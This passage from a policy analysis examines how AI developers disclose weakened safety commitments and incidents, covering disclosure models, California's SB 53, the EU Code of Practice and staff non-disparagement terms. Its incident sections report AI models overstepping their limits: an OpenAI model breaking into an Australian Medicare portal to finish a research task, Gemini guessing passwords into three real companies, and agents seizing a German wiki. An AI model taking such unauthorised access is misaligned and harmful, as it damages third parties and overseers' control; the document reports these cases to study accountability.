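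*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

If *c* is 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent, and readers value each silent company at 0.1. A company at 0.15 would like readers to know that it is better than 0.1, but disclosing would leave it with only 0.05 after subtracting *c*. If *c* is 0.5 or more, no company discloses.

### When readers don't know there is anything to disclose

In 1985 Ronald Dye relaxed the third assumption. Suppose disclosure is free again, but readers think a company has news only with probability *p*. A company without news has to stay silent, and can't prove it has none. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent too, and readers can't tell the two apart.

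Readers who meet with silence face two groups. A share 1 − *p* of all companies have no news, and readers rate them at the average, 0.5. A share *pt* have news below the cutoff, and average *t*/2. Readers therefore value silence at the weighted average of the two, which must equal *t* for the company at the cutoff:

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*] = *t*

This simplifies to *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is:

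*t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that a company has news (*p*) | Share of companies with news that stay silent (*t*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *c* or *p* for an AI developer, and the even spread of *v* is an assumption that keeps the algebra short, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

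In this model, better tracking makes developers less likely to stay silent because it raises *p*. Once an archive shows that a framework file has changed, a developer can't pretend that nothing changed, and readers will wonder why it didn't explain the change. Archives can't show changes in practice, so *p* stays low for those changes and developers can stay silent with little suspicion.

Tracking can also backfire, if outsiders only uncover the news and don't blame the company for withholding it. Add to Verrecchia's version a probability *q* that the truth comes out anyway. The cutoff becomes 2*c*/(1 − *q*), which at *c* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5 is 0.4, twice what it was. The company saves the cost of disclosure and leaves the job to the trackers. But suppose readers also impose a penalty *k* on a company they catch hiding something. At the cutoff:

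*t* − *c* = *q*(*t* − *k*) + (1 − *q*)*t*/2, so *t* = 2(*c* − *qk*)/(1 − *q*)

Every company discloses once the expected penalty *qk* is at least *c*. With the same numbers, a penalty of 0.2 is enough. A tracker that finds unannounced edits is therefore more effective if customers, reporters and regulators treat the failure to announce as a fault in itself.

### What a developer pays and what it gets

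For a developer, *c* is mostly the trouble that follows publication, and part of that trouble is legal. A regulator can enforce a precise promise, and a company that describes precisely how it weakened one has made a dated admission. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk they will accept, partly because a stated figure makes any later weakening visible. That visibility is as good a reason for a cautious company lawyer to leave the figure out as it is for outsiders to want it.

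Disclosure can also prompt an investigation. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, sent the company 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to respond and hand over records. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". A company might conclude that partial disclosure leads to an investigation and complaints about what it left out. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so silence would probably not have spared OpenAI the inquiry, and might have made it worse.

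Security is a better reason to delay an announcement than to withhold it. If Larkfield publishes that its filter misses a certain kind of disguised request, attackers learn what to try, but most of that danger is gone once engineers have repaired the filter. Explaining how a safeguard works does the company more lasting harm, because rivals can copy it. Admitting that a test now happens once a year instead of twice gives them no technique to copy, though they might adopt the lower standard themselves.

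The benefits of disclosure are harder to estimate. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. A customer that builds a product on Larkfield's model would rather hear about a weaker filter from Larkfield than from a newspaper, and may plan around it. Many staff already know about the change and can compare the company's account with what they see at work, so for them *p* is close to 1 and they can draw conclusions from an omission straight away.

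### Does explaining a retreat pay?

In October 2024, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause but did not list the change, and most of the press missed it. When it reversed the promise in February 2026 and explained the reversal, it drew the critical coverage it had mostly avoided the first time. Judging by these two cases, silence served the company better than disclosure, at least for a while.

The comparison is rough, since the second change went further and Anthropic was a much larger company by then. But unexplained edits at other companies fit the same pattern. Meta's unannounced edit of March 2025 and xAI's four unexplained revisions seem to have attracted far less attention than Anthropic's announcement. In Dye's terms, readers didn't hold the silence against these companies because they didn't know there was anything to explain.

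The explanation did help with people who read it closely, such as Williams and Freund, who came to accept the revision. Sympathetic readers have no reason to change their minds about an unexplained edit, so a company with a good reason for its change has the most to gain by explaining it.

Anthropic also lost trust among readers who had taken the old promise to be binding. They complained that the company had not corrected that impression in earlier years, so its silence then probably caused part of the loss of trust in 2026. A company that expects to explain itself eventually has some reason to do it early, before more people come to rely on the old impression.

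### Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold

Under many frameworks, a developer that announces its model has crossed a capability threshold must add safeguards or accept a delay, so it has a financial reason to find that the model is still below the threshold. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for its 2026 rewrite, and note that it could mislead the public about the risk.

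This can happen without anyone lying. Larkfield's rule applies once its model doubles students' success rate at planning to make a pathogen. Suppose six of forty students succeed without the model and eleven of forty succeed with it, which is 1.83 times the rate and just under the threshold. A twelfth plan is borderline. If the graders accept it, the rate has doubled and the launch has to wait for a better filter. Everyone involved knows the consequences of each answer, and a reasonable person could honestly give either.

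The penalty for a wrong answer may not offset this. If a delay would cost Larkfield $20 million and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering a misjudged result, the scandal would have to cost more than $400 million to make the declaration cheaper. Stricter safeguards raise the cost of a delay, so requiring them can make declarations less reliable unless the tests also become easier to check.

A developer can weaken the incentive by letting an outside grader judge borderline plans, or by treating a model as over the threshold whenever it can't rule that out. Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with Astra in August 2026. Under that approach, the company still decides whether it has ruled out that a model is over the threshold.

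Anthropic's 2026 policy mostly takes a different approach, reducing the obligations that follow from a declaration. When the company declares that it has crossed its threshold for automated research, little more than roadmap goals and reports now follows automatically. This should make it easier for the company to be candid about crossing the threshold, but it also means the declaration protects people less.

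The incentive doesn't always determine what a company does. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattack even though its framework then required it to slow development. It did so weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when Congress and the press were watching and wrongly giving a lower rating would have been unusually damaging. The slowdown also turned out to be short. A developer facing less scrutiny and a longer delay might decide differently.

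### Two incidents as a test

Companies face much the same choice about disclosing security incidents as about disclosing changes to a commitment, and incidents are easier to study because someone outside the company often has dated records. Two cases from 2026 are documented well enough to show who knew what and when.

The first involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model, running without the full safeguards of its public products, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal to look for it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the first access to 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia.

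OpenAI discovered the intrusion on its own while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for vulnerability tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

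The public heard about it in late September from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said OpenAI had taken "way too long". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September.

In the second case, Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for several developers. The exercise had a fictional target with the same name as a real company, and Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. In one run Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in two others it used credentials found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped when it identified the companies as real.

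*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified the relevant labs in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, only after questions from the Wall Street Journal, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. By then Google had informed the three companies and the federal authorities.

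| | OpenAI and Medicare | Google and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 June | May |
| Who found it first | OpenAI | Apparently Irregular |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | Late July |
| Developer told those affected | 10 September | By 18 September |
| Public learned | Late September | 18 September |
| What prompted public disclosure | The Australian government's announcement | A newspaper's questions |

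OpenAI knew for about four weeks before it told the agency, and roughly six weeks passed before the public knew. At Google, about seven weeks passed before the public knew.

### Why did they wait?

Google's reasons, given to the Wall Street Journal, were that the intrusions had done no harm and that it didn't regard them as misalignment, since the model had stopped by itself (according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security flaws and report them to the organisation concerned. The comparison is weak because organisations that run bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and the companies Gemini hacked had not invited it to.

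The simple theory does not easily explain Google's other reasons. If its model behaved as well as Google says, this was comparatively good news, and Google should have been eager to disclose it once competitors had reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed its own on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Meta followed on 5 August, KTVU reports. Irregular had run the tests for those companies as well. Google had similar information at about the same time but withheld it for weeks longer. Presumably it expected headlines about an AI hacking three companies, with the fact that the model stopped mentioned only further down, and thought there was a fair chance that nobody would ask.

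OpenAI's delay is harder to interpret, because the company volunteered the information to the agency before anyone there had noticed the intrusion. Part of the public silence after 10 September may also have suited the Australian side. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement", and staff in the minister's office worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

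The four weeks before the email are harder to defend. OpenAI said it needed time to check the facts, but the wait didn't produce an accurate account. The email told Services Australia that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, yet by the end of September the company's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A short provisional notice in August would have let the agency close the hole a month earlier, and correcting it would have embarrassed OpenAI less.

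In other cases, OpenAI said nothing until others reported what had happened. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known about the takeover and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that the company acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties reported them.

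Each of these reports gave outsiders more reason to suspect that OpenAI had further incidents it hadn't mentioned. Dye's model predicts that a company in this position will start to disclose more. OpenAI did so on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on individual cases, the oldest from October 2025. The timing fits the model, but it fits ordinary political pressure just as well, since Hawley had sent his letter a week earlier.

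### A timetable for disclosure

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case under the company's new framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, and investigators then decide whether it deserves publication. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

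Deadlines can make silence informative, because once a deadline passes, readers know that the company is either late or has nothing to report. OpenAI's deadlines don't quite do this, because outsiders can't see when it opens a case and so don't know when the deadline falls. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect a third party belong on the slow track, where OpenAI promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month. Waiting can be reasonable in such cases, because the victim may need time to fix the flaw, but these are also the cases in which someone outside the company most needs to know.

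OpenAI also wants other developers to adopt common rules. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, it notes that the industry has no explicit standard for which misalignment cases developers should disclose. Without one, a reader who compares six incidents at one company with none at another may wrongly conclude that the more forthcoming company has more problems, even though OpenAI cautions that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

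At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Such a rule would benefit OpenAI as well as the public, because a company that has decided to disclose its incidents is better off if its competitors have to disclose theirs.

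## What does the law require developers to disclose about changes?

California and the European Union already require large developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. These explanations go mostly to the public in California and mostly to a regulator in the EU. A developer can satisfy both sets of rules without listing the commitments it weakened, and if it changes its practices without changing the framework's text, the change may never become known.

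### California's rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

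These large developers must publish a framework on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. Larkfield, the invented developer with the pathogen filter, could probably cover outside assessors by saying that it hires them when it sees fit. Because breaking the framework now breaks the law, Larkfield has a reason to prefer that wording to a firm promise.

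A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define the term. Zhu's test for a material change applies to single commitments, but the act refers to the whole framework, so a company could argue that lowering one figure in a 40-page document is not a material modification. That argument would be weak for a safeguard as central as Larkfield's filter, but it might work for a lesser commitment. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the act to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

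The act does not stop a developer from applying a new rule before publishing it. Larkfield could lower its filter standard, release a model and publish the new standard four weeks later. Anthropic's earlier promise to update the public text before any change took effect was stricter. Larkfield would still have to publish a transparency report by the day of the release. The report must summarise Larkfield's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps Larkfield took under its framework. A careful reader might notice the lower standard in that report.

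Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If Larkfield lowered its standard and announced a "stronger" filter policy, the state might have a case. It is harder to bring a case against a company that doesn't mention a change, since the ban concerns statements.

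Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. At the revenue Gallagher reported for early 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, so a customer who finds an unexplained edit can do little more than complain.

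### The EU Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, or they can show it by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. An online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant here.

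The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to assess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. The assessment must record each time the company departed from its framework and why. California law requires a review but not a list of departures.

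Every update needs a changelog that describes "how and why" the framework changed, with a version number and a date. The rule has no exception for immaterial changes. Replacing a framework without announcing it, as Meta did in March 2025, would not meet this requirement.

The company must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming the update. The framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office can object to a weakening on its merits. California's act has no such standard.

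The European public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary of their framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive material. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the same difference for reports on individual models, which California requires developers to post on a public website and the EU requires them to send to regulators.

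The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for new models since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for breaching the Act, not the Code, but a signatory that ignores the Code loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

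### One weakening under both sets of rules

Suppose Larkfield has $2 billion in annual revenue, has signed the Code, and has a new model whose filter stops at most 96% of dangerous requests. On Monday 5 October 2026, it lowers the share of dangerous requests that the filter must stop from 99% to 95%. That same week, it cuts the time it gives its outside attackers from two weeks to an afternoon. Its framework never mentioned how long they would get. To explain the revision, Larkfield writes, "We updated our filter requirements to reflect operational experience".

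| Fact | The public | The EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is now 95% | By 4 November, unless Larkfield can justify redacting the figure | By 12 October, unredacted |
| The standard used to be 99% | Only from a saved copy of the old framework | From the version it already holds |
| Larkfield's stated reason | By 4 November | By 12 October, in the changelog |
| The filter stalled at 96% | Perhaps from the transparency report on the new model | Perhaps from the report Larkfield must send it on the new model |
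| The attackers had only an afternoon | Probably never | Probably only if it asks |

Larkfield's sentence would be accepted as a justification in California, and it arguably describes how and why the framework changed, but it leaves out that the new standard is lower. California's attorney general would start with the same public documents as everyone else, so the AI Office is better placed to notice the change, but only if someone there compares the two versions.

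The penalties also differ enough to affect Larkfield's decision. If delaying a launch would cost it $20 million, a single $1 million fine would do little to deter it, whereas a fine of 3% of its turnover would be $60 million.

### Incidents

Both systems require developers to report incidents, but mostly in confidence. In California, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without names.

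The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, they must report a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. OpenAI's Medicare breach apparently hurt nobody, so it would qualify only if the model had deceived OpenAI in this way.

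The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, so a report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency. This assumes that the breach was serious enough and that the Code covers an unreleased model attacking a target outside Europe, which is debatable. Neither system would have required OpenAI to warn the Australian agency.

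### Two frameworks at one company

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a second framework written for regulators. OpenAI (2026) describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public document focused on "specific regulatory obligations". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also includes practices that the law does not require.

It is therefore unclear which document California can enforce. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the older documents seem to fit that definition. A company could still argue that only the document it published to comply with the law counts. If a court agreed, OpenAI could break a promise found only in its Preparedness Framework without being penalized for noncompliance, but the law would still prohibit it from misleading the public about having done so.

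A commitment may therefore gain legal force when a developer moves it into a compliance document, and lose that force when the developer moves it out. The wording can also change, as it did when Anthropic moved its passage on security audits. Developers published an account for eight of these moves, but Zhu found that they fully announced only two of the eight.

A developer's safety policy and its compliance document can also temporarily differ. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in the Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026 and updated the compliance document to match on 24 July, so the two thresholds apparently differed for 16 days.

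In March 2026 Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four risk categories of its compliance document. The changelog gives a reason, "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but does not state whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Readers cannot check, because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier text from its portal. The entry still seems to satisfy the company's promise, in the same document, to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. That promise goes beyond California's requirement.

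The law has also brought commitments back. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, covers manipulation in its compliance document, and Anthropic added early risk tiers for it in March 2026. Both companies were probably responding to the Code.

### Did disclosure improve after January 2026?

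Early figures show no improvement in disclosure since SB 53 took effect. Developers failed to clearly announce 60% of material changes (92 of 153) in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% (160 of 239) in the five since. The share of material changes they did not mention at all rose from 23% to 35%.

This does not show that the law made disclosure worse, because the two groups don't include all the same companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and SB 53 may not cover Naver. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose and Google DeepMind's fell, while their combined rate barely changed, from 61% to 63%. We also can't learn much about the EU's rules from these figures, since all eight revisions came before the Commission could enforce them.

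A company can give the kind of justification SB 53 requires without informing its readers. Microsoft's changelog entry about its review schedule, for example, vaguely cites "regulatory obligations." California and the EU both require a yearly review, so the legal minimum may have led Microsoft to reduce its promised reviews from every six months to once a year.

### Has anyone broken the rules?

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is building his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His inquiry into xAI concerns sexualised images made by its chatbot, not its safety framework.

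According to an unconfirmed report, The Midas Project, a watchdog, complained that OpenAI violated the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A complaint would not establish a violation, because the state would have to show which promise OpenAI broke, and OpenAI's framework is open to interpretation. For example, a dispute over its rule on misalignment safeguards could depend on how much internal use counts as "large-scale".

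xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 is easier to assess. xAI loosened 24 commitments, and Zhu found no published account of the revision. If xAI is a large developer under the act, and if the changes were material, it owed the public a justification by 30 July. Zhu was studying changelogs, not investigating compliance, and does not accuse xAI of a violation. But this is the kind of duty an attorney general could check in an afternoon, since the justification is either on the company's website or it isn't.

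Meta's case is less clear. Its changelog recorded the end of the "Do not release" rule without giving a reason. SB 53 requires developers to justify a material modification but does not specify whether one general explanation can cover a revision with 81 material changes.

### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Larkfield's entry would read "Filter standard lowered from 99% to 95%". Regulators and auditors could see where to ask questions, and a company could no longer use one phrase about flexibility to obscure several weakened commitments.

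Writing the entries takes little staff time. If each entry took an hour, Meta's 81 changes would take one person about two weeks. The staff who negotiated the new text presumably already have a marked-up copy, and Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of its revisions.

The indirect drawbacks are more serious. Lawyers worried about creating dated admissions might advise companies to write shorter, vaguer frameworks that leave less to weaken. Companies might also put off useful corrections. Some entries would be open to dispute, because about a quarter of the loosened commitments in Zhu's data also became stricter in some respect. A company could also list so many trivial edits that readers miss the important ones. In Anthropic's marked-up copy of version 3.1, nine of the 15 edits produced the five material changes, and the other six were editorial.

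Requiring developers to publish a marked-up copy and a list of only the commitments they weakened, removed or moved would avoid much of this. The list would be shorter than a full one, and omissions would be easy to catch. Developers might still write vaguer frameworks, and this risk is greater in California than in the EU because SB 53 sets no minimum for what developers must promise in a framework.

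Zhu's evidence for the duty is also thin, since he traced only one revision with a marked-up copy. But a trial would take little work, because the AI Office receives successive versions of each signatory's framework and could compare them without any new law. The Office also chairs a European Commission taskforce of signatories, meant to make the application of the Code coherent, which would be a natural place to agree that "how" a framework changed includes the direction of the change.

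### New York, Illinois and Washington

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet influenced any revision.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which could uncover things that comparing texts cannot, such as Larkfield's afternoon of testing. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 53 required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks audits could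 return under California's next governor.

All these state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI. The order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for military work.

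A federal law that replaced SB 53 could remove the 30-day duty altogether. Debate over the rival proposals for Congress has mostly concerned who may block a model and who audits it, with little attention to how developers announce revisions. Critics of the draft that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 called it weaker than the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill. Profile reports that Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators and set no common licensing standard for them. After the criticism, an Anthropic official promised a second look at the risk thresholds and measures to stop companies from choosing the most lenient auditor. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected that the draft would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups. Anthropic had not produced a final version at the time of Profile's report.

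The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 creates no legal duty to disclose changes. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might notice a change in practice, but a company could ignore the auditor or leave the accord without breaking any law.

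### What investors must hear

Under US securities law, developers with listed shares, which have included Anthropic since November 2026, must also file regular reports and may not mislead investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. They have no general duty to reveal every important fact. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading statements to investors, though a half-truth can.

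Under that distinction, a company that leaves a weakened commitment out of its changelog may face less legal risk than one that describes the change as an improvement. The test also depends on what matters to shareholders, who might welcome a looser filter standard if it allowed a launch a month earlier.

Sometimes the same rules lead a developer to disclose a change that would improve its safety. For example, Anthropic's investors learned of its training delay five weeks before the company announced the delay as a safety measure.

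## What discourages employees from disclosing changes?

If Larkfield, the invented developer, cut the time it gives outside attackers to an afternoon, its engineers would know the same day, but a tracker that compares texts would miss it. Employees are often the only people who could report such a change. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that protecting whistleblowers can bring out information that developers don't publish.

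OpenAI's staff reported something similar in 2024. In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet its own launch date. Employees told the newspaper they had "squeezed" the process. OpenAI's framework did not change that spring, and the story appeared about two months after the launch.

Most employees who notice a change in a safety commitment say nothing in public. Contracts are the best-known reason, but OpenAI has withdrawn its harshest terms. Money, the law and employees' own doubts may now matter more.

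### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested shares, which they had already earned, unless they promised never to criticise the company. According to Business Insider, equity often makes up most of a tech worker's pay, and a Californian employment lawyer called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI's separation letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox, wrote that the release banned them from criticizing OpenAI for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

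The ban on acknowledging the agreement made its other terms more effective. New recruits could not learn about the terms from people who had left, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because of a contract or had nothing to complain about.

After Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that had his signature and contained provisions for taking equity back. According to a second Vox report, excerpted by Hasnain, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon had signed the separation letter. Altman and Kwon were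 responsible for the terms whether or not they had read them closely.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, the company also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms (the latter typically bar people from recruiting former colleagues). It said it would remove non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly describes the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

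After the memo, OpenAI could still hurt critics by keeping them from selling their units. It was a private company, and staff could sell only in sales that it organised. In June 2024 it said that current and former employees would have equal access to these sales.

### What the contracts say now

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the old agreements. They alleged that staff had to waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). In August, OpenAI responded to growing criticism by saying that it had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May, the Press Herald (2024) reports. That goes further than the May statement, which left mutual agreements in force.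 Either OpenAI had since dropped this exception or its spokesperson left it out. Outsiders still rely mainly on these 2024 statements for information about OpenAI's current terms.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause existed.

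Much less is public about the terms at Google DeepMind and xAI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta employee, alleges that her severance agreement broke an SEC rule, according to a letter from Grassley to Mark Zuckerberg. The rule prohibits companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC.

These concessions leave in place ordinary confidentiality terms, which Bloomberg calls standard practice at many tech companies. Only a non-disparagement clause would forbid a former Larkfield engineer from giving her opinion that the company is reckless. But her confidentiality agreement probably forbids her from saying that the attackers had one afternoon, because that is a fact about internal testing. So the 2024 reforms made it much safer to criticise a developer in general terms than to report the particular change outsiders need to know about.

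### Good reasons for secrecy

Some of that confidentiality protects the public, since an employee who describes a filter's weak spots may help attackers. Homewood and colleagues also worry about theft of model weights and of the unwritten know-how behind them. As an example of misused access, they cite an Amazon Web Services insider who found a misconfigured system during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's stored banking data.

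Companies also need staff to argue frankly about unfinished results. An engineer may be less willing to write "this test looks worthless" in a draft if she expects it to appear in a newspaper.

These reasons support confidentiality far better than non-disparagement, because a former employee's criticism of managers doesn't help anyone steal a model. They also don't support keeping everything confidential. Larkfield could keep its filter's weak spots secret and still let staff say how many hours the attackers had. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal's older law review article about algorithmic bias, proposes whistleblower protection as a counterweight to trade secrecy, because companies can otherwise use property rights to keep outsiders from examining their systems.

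### Shares, visas and the next job

Equity can keep an employee quiet even if no contract mentions criticism. Suppose a Larkfield engineer holds $3 million in vested shares. If her disclosure lowered the company's value by 1%, she would lose $30,000. If she thought there was a 5% chance that Larkfield would find a way to cancel her shares, her expected loss from cancellation would be $150,000. A company may therefore never need to carry out such a threat to keep employees quiet. Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is weak evidence of how many people the threat silenced.

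Employees who resign or are fired usually lose their unvested shares. Shares typically vest in instalments, and the next batch is often only months away, so a worried employee repeatedly has a reason to wait before disclosing.

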